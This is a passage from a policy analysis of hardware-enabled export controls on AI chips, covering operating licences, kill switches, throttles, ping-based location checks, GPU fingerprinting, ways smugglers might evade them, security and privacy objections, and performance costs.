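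The example licence in the paper allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. An idle chip uses none of its allowance, so a smuggler could save up licences and use them after moving the chip. Petrie suggests that the regulator could refuse to issue new licences without signed proof that the chip has used its old ones.

Recording used licences is also awkward, because an owner could rewrite ordinary flash memory. Petrie would instead use spare eFuses, tiny fuses that the chip can burn once and never restore, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life could start a new licence only every 18 days, or every three months with 20 fuses. The unused part of a licence also disappears when the chip loses power, so every restart would burn another fuse. Alternatively,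 the chip could generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs no record of old licences but requires contact with the regulator after every restart.

According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that it also has the secure memory the scheme needs, but did not determine how much of that memory is free. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that deployment would be possible within a year.

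Petrie's licence gives a chip permission to compute, and Petrie mentions location only as something a licence application might include. The licence would become a geofence if the issuer renewed it only after the chip passed a location check. For a server licensed for Malaysia, landmarks would ping each chip before its licence ran out, and the issuer would send a new licence only if the replies were fast enough. If the server were moved to Shenzhen, its chips would fail the check and stop within days or weeks, depending on how much allowance they had left.

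Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. Their servers could still distribute the licences. He also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that a thief would need more than one key.

### Disabling by command

Firmware that can halt a chip when its licence expires could presumably also halt it on receiving a signed command. With such a kill switch, lawful owners would not have to renew their licences regularly. But the switch works only if the command reaches the chip, and Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

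A kill switch therefore works best on customers who stay connected, and most of those are lawful. It might still work against a smuggler who rents the chips out over the internet, if the command could get through the firewall. Stopping a more careful smuggler requires a "deadman's switch", which disables the chip unless it receives a new permission.

### Slower chips and smaller clusters

A failed check could slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in RAND's version of offline licensing, a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who buy a licence, is a commercial precedent.

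Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) at Princeton have designed throttles for this kind of partial shutdown, although their aim was to restrain dangerous AI systems, not to catch smugglers. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, they simulated an A100 running language models. When they cut its main shared cache, a store of fast on-chip memory, to an eighth of its capacity, the chip processed prompts up to 80% more slowly but generated text at nearly its normal speed. When they made the cache respond eight times more slowly, text generation slowed by 80% and prompt processing was nearly unaffected. A geofence would need both throttles because each slows mainly one stage.

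The added circuitry is negligible, but it has to be built into new chips. GPUs already have circuits that vary their clock speeds, so a firmware update might be enough for a cruder slowdown. The simulations covered only running trained models, so they provide little evidence about training. An 80% cut in performance is also a mild penalty for an export control. A buyer in China would need five throttled chips to replace one unthrottled chip, compared with a hundred if each ran at RAND's figure of 1% of full performance.

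Another option is to leave each chip at full speed but restrict its connections to other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of closely connected chips, but a finished model can run on far fewer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but an outside connection too slow for training. Ansari reports a proposal to limit traffic outside an approved group to less than 1 GB per second.

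A networking limit built permanently into the chip would apply in Malaysia as much as in Shenzhen. It would be a geofence only if a failed location check triggered it. It also may not hold back training for long. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and rates chip-level networking limits as speculative. O'Gara and colleagues add that a few compromised chips could pass results between groups that are supposed to be separate. A smuggler trying to defeat a licence scheme, by contrast, has to unlock every chip.

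### What newer designs add, and how long they would take

Petrie acknowledges that his 2024 design is open to physical attack. His 2025 paper proposes replacing the single firmware check with thousands of small "security blocks" built into the chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and halts it when the block's own allowance runs out. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100.

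The newer design also avoids the shortage of fuses. Every block starts with an allowance of zero, generates a random number and waits for a licence that matches it. The blocks hold only a public key, so an attacker who reads it gains nothing.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie wrote with three co-authors, would move enforcement to the kind of attached processor already proposed for location checks and seal it with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. All the chip's data would pass through this processor, and a break-in could trigger fuses that permanently disable the chip. Ansari thinks one enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but warns that it creates a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much the extra processor would reduce performance. The enclosure must also let out the heat of a chip that draws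 hundreds of watts, and it may keep technicians from making repairs.

The main attraction of an attached processor is that makers could fit it to existing chips within two to three years, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates. That estimate looks optimistic for an enclosure meant to resist a government laboratory, since the designers, according to Ansari, expect that high physical security "could take several years."

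Ansari cites the 2024 CNAS paper's estimate that mechanisms built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, the chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 and widespread between 2032 and 2034. They could spread faster than that. Petrie's 2025 paper cites Luke Emberson and David Owen's finding that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had the mechanism, such chips would supply half of the total after 10 months and about 94% after 40.

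Firmware is the only route that could take effect within about a year, and even for firmware, the expectations of 2024 now look too optimistic. Two years after Petrie's first paper, Ansari rated software-based location checks as near-term but still classed off-switches and remote disabling as needing research and development.

### Failing open or failing closed

When a chip cannot reach the licence server that checks it, it can either keep running (*fail open*) or stop (*fail closed*). A smuggler can defeat a geofence that fails open by unplugging the network cable. If the geofence fails closed, a broken cable or a cyberattack on the server can shut down lawful customers' chips.

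A chip that cannot renew its operating licence keeps working until the licence expires, then stops. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests that licences should last for days, so that operators have time to restore the connection or to send licence requests by satellite or on a physical storage device. Licences could last much longer if the only aim were to deter smuggling. A month is less than 2% of a chip's five-year life, so a buyer in Shenzhen would get little use from a month's licence. Short licences matter more for another of Petrie's aims, letting regulators halt dangerous AI development in an emergency.

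But a longer licence only delays a shutdown. Petrie notes that the chips would be disabled permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuer's private key, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

Inconclusive checks are probably a bigger practical problem than lost connections. O'Gara and colleagues say that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted country when its reply is too slow to rule that out. This is a reasonable way to choose whom to investigate, but it would be a very bad rule for renewing licences, because IAPS expects that the strictest distance bound might fail to clear more than half of legitimate chips. The issuer would have to distinguish "not shown to be in Malaysia" from "shown to be elsewhere", and have someone investigate the doubtful cases before the licence ran out.

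An air-gapped data centre needs separate arrangements. Under the 2024 design, its owner could email the chips' IDs to the regulator, receive a batch of licence files and carry them inside. The 2025 design would also require sending out about 10 kB of random numbers for each renewal. Petrie admits this may worry operators who use air gaps to stop data from leaving. Neither procedure shows where the chips are, because a landmark cannot measure a chip's response time when messages are carried by hand, so the regulator would have to rely on inspections. If inspections were six months apart and licences lasted six months, a chip stolen just after an inspection could run for almost that long.

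A fail-open kill switch would be no trouble for such a site, but it would also do nothing about a smuggler who built one.

### Disabling or reporting

The argument for disabling chips is that it makes smuggled ones less valuable. Once a server is in Shenzhen, BIS can use a location report to pursue the exporter, but it is unlikely to get the server back, and the buyer can still use it for years. If the chips will stop working within weeks, the buyer has little reason to pay for them. Petrie makes this argument, as do Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They claim that firmware locks would reduce the number of working chips smugglers can supply, not that the locks would be unbreakable.

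Supporters also argue that disabling chips could make broader export controls unnecessary. O'Gara and colleagues imagined that the United States might extend controls to third countries to prevent smuggling through them, and that it could avoid doing so by deactivating chips that turned up in restricted countries. BIS has since extended its licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries, so the United States now faces this trade-off. Petrie goes further and suggests that Nvidia might win permission to sell licensed chips to customers who cannot buy them at all today.

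Those who prefer reporting want people to decide what follows from a failed check. Avellar and Grunewald design their mechanisms to detect violations, and leave enforcement to investigators who first confirm that something is wrong. Kit Conklin makes a more political case in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era of 'trusted trade'*, writing that earlier proposals for geofencing and kill switches met strong industry resistance over cost, reliability and foreign sales, and that they stalled or ended up too weak to be useful. A duty to tell BIS when a chip appears in the wrong place is less demanding for everyone involved.

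Nvidia is the most prominent opponent of disabling chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its 2025 reply to China's worries, called backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia accepts optional monitoring software that the user controls.

Part of this argument does not apply to operating licences, because Nvidia objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge, and every owner would know about a licence scheme. CNAS maintains that neither verification nor licensing requires secret monitoring or back doors. The parking-brake objection still applies. An owner who has paid for the chip would need someone else's permission to use it, and for a foreign government that permission would probably come from Washington. Ansari considers this the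 principal objection to remote disabling and expects many states to find it unacceptable. Several countries could share the power to withhold licences, but nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail.

The industry has also resisted location reporting, though less of that resistance has lasted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, as saying that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this". IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that by 1 December Nvidia was saying it would itself require certain overseas cloud providers to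 verify where its chips are. The company has made no comparable move towards disabling chips.

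## How could the checks be evaded, and would they make chips less secure?

An owner can defeat a location check by blocking its report or falsifying it. How much protection the check needs depends on the attacker. IAPS uses three classes of attacker, taken from the 2024 CNAS paper on operating licences. "Minimally adversarial" owners, such as US technology companies, spend little on cheating and strongly want to avoid discovery. "Covertly adversarial" ones, such as international shell companies, will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. "Openly adversarial" attackers, such as a hostile state's intelligence agency, spend heavily and don't mind being discovered.

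Even GPS would probably keep the first group honest. Smuggling involves the other two, sometimes in the same deal. The shell company in Malaysia has to look respectable until the servers have gone, but the buyer in Shenzhen is beyond the reach of US law and has much less to fear from discovery. Most academic timing schemes assume a weaker opponent than either, because they were developed to catch cloud storage providers that save money by moving customers' data abroad in breach of contract. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work against smugglers.

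### What the check relies on

A ping-based check works only if the chip's key stays secret, its firmware runs as intended, the landmark servers are trustworthy and the chip is connected. The costs below are ranked only roughly, without price estimates.

| What has to hold | What happens if it fails | Cost to a smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation key stays inside the chip | Another machine can answer in the chip's name | High for every chip |
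| The firmware uses the key only as intended | The chip signs replies that it should refuse to sign | High for the first chip, low for others with the same flaw |
| The landmarks and the register of approved sites are honest | A false time or record clears the chip | High, and higher with more independent landmarks |
| The chip is switched on and connected | No reply arrives | Almost nothing |

Researchers have examined the key more closely than the other parts. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation depends on an identity fused into the hardware and on trust in the company's keys. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design this system to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. An attacker with that access and the right laboratory equipment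 might extract the key. The attacker could then leave a decoy in Malaysia to answer the pings while the real chip ran in Shenzhen.

Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* (2025) reports that Daniel Genkin, a professor there, found major hardware vulnerabilities in trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are supposed to keep such keys safe. Cloud customers normally use TEEs to protect themselves from the company that runs the machine. In a location check, the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who can keep the chip on a workbench for months. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks TEEs could replace trust in people with constraints that outsiders can verify, but is unsure whether their security assumptions are acceptable.

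Each chip has its own key, so a stolen key can hide only one chip. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to steal 10,000 keys and would probably ruin some of the chips in the process. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues, on similar grounds, that they would still deter large data-centre projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

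That argument works for keys but much less well for firmware. Finding a firmware flaw may take a skilled team months, but the same flaw exists on every chip that runs that version, and the team can sell what it knows, so the cost per chip falls as the operation grows. An organised smuggler would therefore probably do better to look for a firmware flaw than to extract keys, and the maker's ability to get fixes onto chips matters at least as much as the strength of the key storage.

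A dishonest landmark server could report a shorter ping time than it measured. The *BFT-PoLoc* calculation tolerates some dishonest servers, but only where several are close enough to the chip to give a useful reading. If a region has one nearby landmark, that server alone can approve a chip's location. The register of approved sites matters as much, because someone who could change a chip's entry from Jakarta to Kuala Lumpur would not need to tamper with the pings.

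A smuggler might also evade the check without breaking anything, by putting the chips where the location estimate is ambiguous. Seoul, for instance, is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, and a verifier that relied on a landmark in Tokyo might be unable to tell which city a chip was in. With a landmark in Seoul, the verifier could usually tell. A signal from Seoul needs at least 4 ms to reach Qingdao and return, even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so any faster reply rules Qingdao out. Unlike a stolen key, this is a weakness the verifier can fix by renting another server.

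### Identifying a chip without a stored key

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical differences from other chips instead. No two GPUs are manufactured exactly alike, and small differences affect the timing of their internal operations. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) used such differences to recognise devices through their web browsers, which can help with security but also lets websites track people.

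In the registration phase, before a chip is sold, the maker runs a test program on it many times with different random numbers, called seeds, and records the results. In the verification phase, a landmark sends the chip one of those seeds, times the reply, and compares the result with the record. The landmark uses each seed only once, so the owner cannot replay an old answer.

The test program makes the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, which are blocks of circuits that work in parallel, race to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The order in which they succeed depends partly on the individual chip. The seed determines which thread in each block takes part and how long it waits, so a new seed produces a different race. The list of counter values is the fingerprint.

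Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They treated eight of every ten runs as the registered record and tried to identify the chip from the other two by finding the registered fingerprint with the smallest total difference. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from a pair of runs, they identified every chip correctly (interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

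This is a good result for a first attempt, but the sample of 24 chips is very small. If accuracy were 98.5%, the lower end of the interval, checking 100,000 chips once would produce 1,500 wrong answers, and a larger fleet would contain more chips that resemble one another. The scoring was also lenient because it always picked the closest of the 24 registered chips. It therefore measured how well the program tells known chips apart, but not how often it would accept an unregistered chip as a registered one.

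Tee and Happel say others would have to test whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. They also have not ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to forge its answers. As a defence, they suggest developing many different test programs and keeping some in reserve, so that a smuggler who had defeated all the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check.

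Timing may be the hardest problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If an owner could make the chip finish 1% sooner, for example by raising its clock speed, that would save 29 ms, which is more than a signal's 26 ms round trip from Singapore to Shenzhen. The chip could then move to Shenzhen without responding any later. Tee and Happel recognise the general danger, but their paper does not show that the run time is steady enough to rule this out. A fast signed ping could measure the distance instead, with the fingerprint used only to confirm identity, but the distance measurement would then depend on the stored key again.

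Registering enough seeds for daily checks over five years would also occupy each new chip for nearly 12 hours, assuming eight runs per seed, as in the experiment. Registering enough for weekly checks would take less than two hours.

Fingerprints look more promising for inspections, where timing doesn't matter. An inspector with the chip in hand could test whether it is the one that left the factory, regardless of its label or what has happened to its key.

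### What silence can tell a regulator

The easiest way to evade a ping is to leave it unanswered, which requires no laboratory or stolen key. If a chip does not reply, the landmark cannot show whether it has been smuggled to Shenzhen or is broken or air-gapped in Malaysia.

A chip's failure to respond to a location check is most informative when its owner is required to make sure it responds. Nvidia's monitoring service is optional, so, as PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* observes, it can't track operators who avoid it. BIS has no particular reason to suspect an owner who has never joined. Under a mandatory scheme, an owner whose chips stopped responding would at least have to explain why.

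Silence is stronger evidence of diversion when fewer honest owners' chips go silent. In a hypothetical example, smugglers divert 10 of every 1,000 shipments, and all 10 go silent. If 40 of the 990 legitimate shipments also go silent, only one silent shipment in five is a diverted one. If owners had to declare resales, retirements and air-gapped sites, and these declarations accounted for 35 of the 40, then 10 of the 15 unexplained silences would be diversions, or two in three. Requiring owners to explain silence could therefore improve the leads more than a more precise ping would, but only if BIS checked some of the explanations, since smugglers would offer them too.

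IAPS expects that regulators would prefer to watch groups of chips with the same buyer or shipping company. A whole consignment that disappears in one week is much more suspicious than the same number of chips failing one by one. If a chip still replies but suddenly takes much longer or shorter than usual, it may have moved, or it may be in the same rack with its traffic on a new route.

None of this reveals where a chip has gone once it stops responding. BIS would have its last confirmed location, the owner's name, and a reason to send an inspector. The inspector could still be shown dummy servers like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. A one-in-five chance of finding a diversion is an excellent lead for inspectors, but a geofence that shut down every unresponsive shipment would disable the chips of four lawful customers for each smuggler.

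### Would the check expose lawful users?

Critics also worry that location checks could make chips less secure for customers who have done nothing wrong. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, argues that a worldwide ping system would create two new points of attack. One is the trusted execution environment. R Street says that adding a network path to it would endanger the confidentiality and integrity of everything the chip processes, and defeat the environment's purpose. The other is the network of landmarks, which CSET puts at between 39 and 500 servers. Each server would be in contact with chips around the world, and attackers could overwhelm the servers with traffic or manipulate network delays.

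The first half of this argument is too strong. Trusted execution environments already answer outside challenges, which is how remote attestation works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says major cloud providers already use the feature and a location check would merely extend it. In a careful design, the server's main processor relays the messages, so the protected area needs no network connection of its own. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report in which software experts said location verification was possible without compromising a chip's security.

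The check could still make chips less secure, because it would add code close to the chip's most sensitive secrets. That code would run regularly, even on machines whose owners never wanted attestation. A bug in it could be serious, and only a review of the actual firmware could show how likely one is. Genkin's research is less relevant to this risk because the weaknesses he found involve physical attacks, which could help an owner cheat but would not let a remote hacker into a lawful customer's chip.

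R Street's point about overwhelming the landmarks applies mainly to geofencing. If chips must pass a check to renew their operating licences, a long enough outage stops lawful customers' work. Under a reporting scheme, a week-long server outage means BIS misses a week of readings, but the chips keep running.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes encryption back doors, is more concerned about what attackers might learn. The group's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that American and allied customers would use the same chips as everyone else. A hostile state that found a flaw in the mechanism could perhaps collect the locations of chips in government, military and infrastructure systems.

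Supporters reply that the checks would collect little information. A signed ping contains nothing about the model a chip is training or the data it is processing. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, a timing check can confirm a location without sending any additional data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, and that power patterns could reveal when a company trains its models. A location accurate to about 50 miles (80 km) is much less revealing. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that Nvidia's pilot used such existing data-centre telemetry to estimate a chip's country or region without modifying the chip.

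A location check collects data comparable to telemetry, but it has to send the result to someone else, while a company that monitors its own GPUs can choose to keep the readings to itself. TechNet, a US industry association, has raised data sovereignty as an objection to the bill. The concern is understandable for a foreign government whose data centres would report to an American company.

The register is probably more sensitive than any ping. It would list owners, serial numbers and approved sites, perhaps with street addresses, whereas a ping can locate a chip only to within 50 miles. The Action Fund stresses that companies would hold the data and tell the government only about credible signs of diversion or tampering. That limits government surveillance but does not protect the companies from hackers. CSET's proposal to give the register to a single body is better for catching smugglers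 but would put all the data in one place. A military site could avoid the pings by relying on audits, but its chips would presumably still be in the register.

The privacy objection does apply to reporting, but the risk is theft of the register's data rather than surveillance through the chip. Securing the register well and storing as little in it as possible would address much of that risk.

### The added danger of an off-switch

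The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's gravest warning is that attackers could use the mechanism to disable chips, perhaps in hospitals or critical infrastructure, where a sudden failure could kill people. This danger comes from a built-in ability to disable chips, which a program that can only sign a random number lacks. A bad enough bug in such a program might still give an intruder access to something else.

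The Center cites the Senate bill to argue that the checks would go beyond reporting to disabling chips. The bill would direct the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips. The Center writes that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, but a study would not require them to. The Action Fund overstates the opposite case when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* features that could impair how a chip works, such as kill switches and geofencing. That would stop BIS from using the bill to demand a geofence, but it would not stop Nvidia from building one or Congress from ordering one later.

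Both sides also argue about the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read users' messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a serious design flaw, and the chip was never widely adopted. The Center treats it as a warning about deliberate weaknesses. The Action Fund answers that a location check needs no new hardware, cannot read anyone's data, and would not be a secret government programme.

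The Action Fund has the stronger argument about location reporting, because a location check gives nobody access to what a chip computes, whereas Clipper gave the government access to what people said. The Center also misdescribes Clipper's flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the back door. The researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to keep the encryption and shut the government out. Clipper is therefore at least as much a reason to worry that owners will evade a mechanism as that outsiders will exploit it. The comparison is closer for a kill switch, which would also give someone other than the owner a special power over the device. CNAS notes that Clipper and Apple's Secure Enclave both belong to the broad category of hardware-enabled mechanisms, so the risk depends on the design.

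The two main ways of disabling chips carry different risks if someone steals the controlling key. With a kill switch, the thief could shut down every chip the command reaches, most of which would belong to lawful customers. With operating licences, the thief could issue new licences to keep smuggled chips running, but could not cut short the licences that lawful owners already hold. To hurt those owners, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licences ran out, which would give the operators some warning. Expiring licences therefore seem safer for lawful users, despite the trouble of renewing them.

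The Center's last security argument is that old chips may keep a flawed mechanism long after the maker has stopped fixing it. Reporting programs have the same problem, but the owner of an old chip could be allowed to delete the program and accept occasional inspections instead. The owner of a geofenced chip would first need the maker to release the lock.

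## How much computing performance would be lost?

A location check or a geofence could reduce a lawful customer's computing time in three ways. The chip has to sign replies, it might have to run in a protected mode that encrypts its data, and a geofence might stop it by mistake. Signing takes almost no computing time, and a location check does not need the protected mode. Mistaken stops could waste very little computing time or a great deal, depending mostly on how often the checks run and how quickly the customer can recover.

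### Answering the check

The CHIPS Alliance, which publishes open-source chip designs, offers a security block for data-centre chips that takes 2.332 ms to produce one signature. Microchip, a chip maker, lists 7.2 ms for a security module. Neither figure comes from an Nvidia GPU, but the load is so small that even a tenfold error would not matter.

One 2.332 ms signature per hour takes up about 0.00006% of the hour. A ping-based check typically repeats the exchange 20 times, which takes 47 ms, or 0.0013% of an hour. If the check runs once a day, the share falls to 0.00005%. Even these figures overstate the loss, because a separate security processor can do the signing while the chip's main computing units keep working.

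The closest system to a chip geofence in use today is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service, which runs signed integrity checks daily or on demand. Nvidia describes its monitoring program as "low-footprint" but gives no measurement. The program only reads data from the machine, so it cannot act as a geofence.

Identifying a chip by its physical fingerprint takes more computing time. Tee and Happel's test occupies the GPU's computing units for about 2.9 seconds, or 0.08% of an hour. That is a small loss for one chip, but chips in a large training run regularly wait for one another. If 10,000 chips ran the test at once, the run would lose about 2.9 seconds, but if they took turns, each pause could hold up the whole cluster, and the pauses would add up to about eight hours. The verifier would therefore have to test the chips together or between jobs.

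### Does a location check need the protected mode?

Nvidia's protected mode, confidential computing, turns the GPU into a trusted execution environment and encrypts data passing between the GPU and the rest of the machine.

Confidential computing mode and a location check both use the key stored in the chip, but a supported chip can sign a challenge with the mode switched off. Nvidia's documentation for its attestation software lists "general GPU attestation (non-CC)" separately and does not require a protected virtual machine for it. A signed ping carries no customer data, so it does not need the mode's protection.

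Even for customers who use the mode, attestation is typically a one-time step at startup and does not delay individual requests afterwards, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Most of the mode's slowdown comes from encrypting data and commands while the chip works. That slowdown should not be attributed to a location check, though it could matter for a more ambitious scheme that controls which chips may work together.

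### What the protected mode costs

The performance loss on the H100 was substantial. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two language models on a single chip. Confidential computing mode reduced total output by 15.0% for the smaller model and 17.5% for the larger, and answers took 22% and 28% longer to begin. (The paper reports output losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by output with the mode on instead of off.)

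The losses looked far worse for training. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the worst model. The GPUs exchanged that model's updates in 142 separate batches per step and had to encrypt and authenticate every transfer. With fewer, larger batches, the slowdown fell to 3.03 times.

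But these training results come from an emulation, which is a poor guide to chips with built-in encryption for the links between GPUs. Nvidia had not released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' computing units. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that Nvidia left the links between H100s unencrypted for performance reasons and was expected to add encryption with Blackwell.

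For Blackwell there are now direct measurements. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on one server with the mode on and off. The server had eight B200s. Their results, converted here to the share of output lost, depend heavily on the job (a token is a word or part of a word):

| Work | B200s used | Output lost |
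|---|---|---|
| Running a model, updated software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Running a model, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Running a model, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| Running a model, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% |
| Running a model, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | About 14% |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 10–12% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | About 19% |

The very large loss on one chip is mainly a software problem. With the mode on, standard software makes the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the CPU. Moving that transfer into the background removes most of the delay. The CPU also sends the GPU many small jobs, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test, the GPU needed about 185 such jobs per step, which lengthened a 4.5 ms step by 2.3 ms. Bundling the jobs avoids most of this added time.

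Training loses more performance than running a finished model because software cannot remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. The calculations themselves run at almost full speed, and the mode does not increase power use.

Nvidia's tests on the newer B300 found losses of 1.0% to 7.5% when running a large model. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings it tested lost 2% or less. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so both sets of results come from companies with a commercial interest in them. The results broadly agree, however, and Asad and Grunseid also published the 39% loss. For the next generation, Rubin, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" but gives no figures.

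None of these tests went beyond one server. Asad and Grunseid explain that the mode blocks the direct transfers GPUs in different servers normally use, so the data has to go through the CPUs instead. A training run on 10,000 chips could therefore lose much more than 12%.

### Wrongful stops

Nobody has published measurements from a deployed geofence on AI chips, so any rate of wrongful stops is an assumption. Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that geofencing would drive up power consumption and require "huge amounts of software". But he gave no measurements, and he was discussing devices that work out their own location from radio and network signals, so his warning is weak evidence about a data-centre chip that signs an occasional ping.

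Suppose that one check in a million wrongly stops a chip. A single chip checked hourly would be stopped once in 114 years, but a cluster of 10,000 chips would go through 240,000 checks a day and have a chip wrongly stopped about every four days. If a training run needs all its chips, each stop can halt the whole run.

Let *N* be the number of chips, *p* the chance that a check wrongly stops one, *T* the hours between checks, and *L* the hours of work the run loses at each stop. As long as stops rarely overlap,

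share of computing time lost ≈ *N* × *p* × *L* / *T*.

With 10,000 chips and *p* at one in a million, the results are:

| Checks | One wrongful stop every | Loss if each stop costs 1 hour | Loss if each stop costs 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 4 days | 1% | 24% |
| Daily | 100 days | 0.04% | 1% |
| Weekly | 700 days | 0.006% | 0.14% |

At the failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators of a cluster this size already replace about 45 broken chips a year. Hourly checks would add 88 wrongful stops a year, but weekly checks would add about one every two years.

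The one-in-a-million rate may be too optimistic. If one check in 10,000 failed wrongly, hourly checks would stop a chip every hour, and no large training run could continue for long. Errors also would not be independent in practice, because a faulty landmark server or a change in an internet provider's routes could affect every chip in a building at once.

Companies that run finished models would lose less computing performance, because they can spread many copies of a model across separate servers. If a wrongful stop took one eight-chip server out of use, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose 0.08% of its capacity until the server returned.

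### Reducing the damage

The simplest way to reduce wrongful stops is to check less often. Checking weekly instead of hourly cuts them by a factor of 168. A smuggled chip may then work for up to a week before it fails a check, but that is still too short to be of much use to a buyer.

A *grace period* lets a chip keep running after a failed check while the verifier tries again and, if necessary, someone investigates. A second attempt would clear most failures caused by brief congestion, but it would help less if the chip's traffic had moved permanently to a slower route, so the grace period has to be long enough for a person to investigate. A smuggler would get the same extra days, and could extend them forever by restarting the chip unless the design prevents a restart from resetting the grace period.

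Spare chips let a run resume without waiting for that investigation. Suppose the operator replaces a whole server each time, and the issuer takes a week to release the stopped chip. With hourly checks, fewer than two servers would be out of use on average, and five spare servers would be enough more than 99% of the time. Those five hold 40 chips, or 0.4% of the cluster. Spares help much less if a common fault stops hundreds of chips together. Spares also need valid permissions and location checks, because a smuggler could otherwise claim that a missing server was a spare in storage.

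A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a training run's progress. If the operator saves one every hour, a sudden stop destroys half an hour of work on average. Bringing in a spare server and restarting takes another half-hour, which gives the one-hour loss assumed in the table. Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes up time and storage. Smugglers can save checkpoints too, so when a geofence stops their chips in Shenzhen, they keep the half-trained model and can continue training it on other chips.

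Chips could instead have their location checked only at startup. Scott Best of Rambus, which designs security hardware, told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip could include authenticated network measurements in its startup process. If the check wrongly stopped a chip, the operator would find out before a run began rather than in the middle of it. Servers normally have to be switched off for shipping, so a check at the next startup could catch one that had moved. But a smuggler who fooled the check once could leave the chip running indefinitely, whereas an expiring operating licence would require another successful check.

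A scheme that only reports a chip's location avoids this whole category of loss.

### When slower chips are the purpose

Some designs slow a chip or restrict its connections outside an approved area instead of switching it off. This loss of performance is the intended penalty, so it should count as a drawback of the scheme only if it also affects chips in approved areas.

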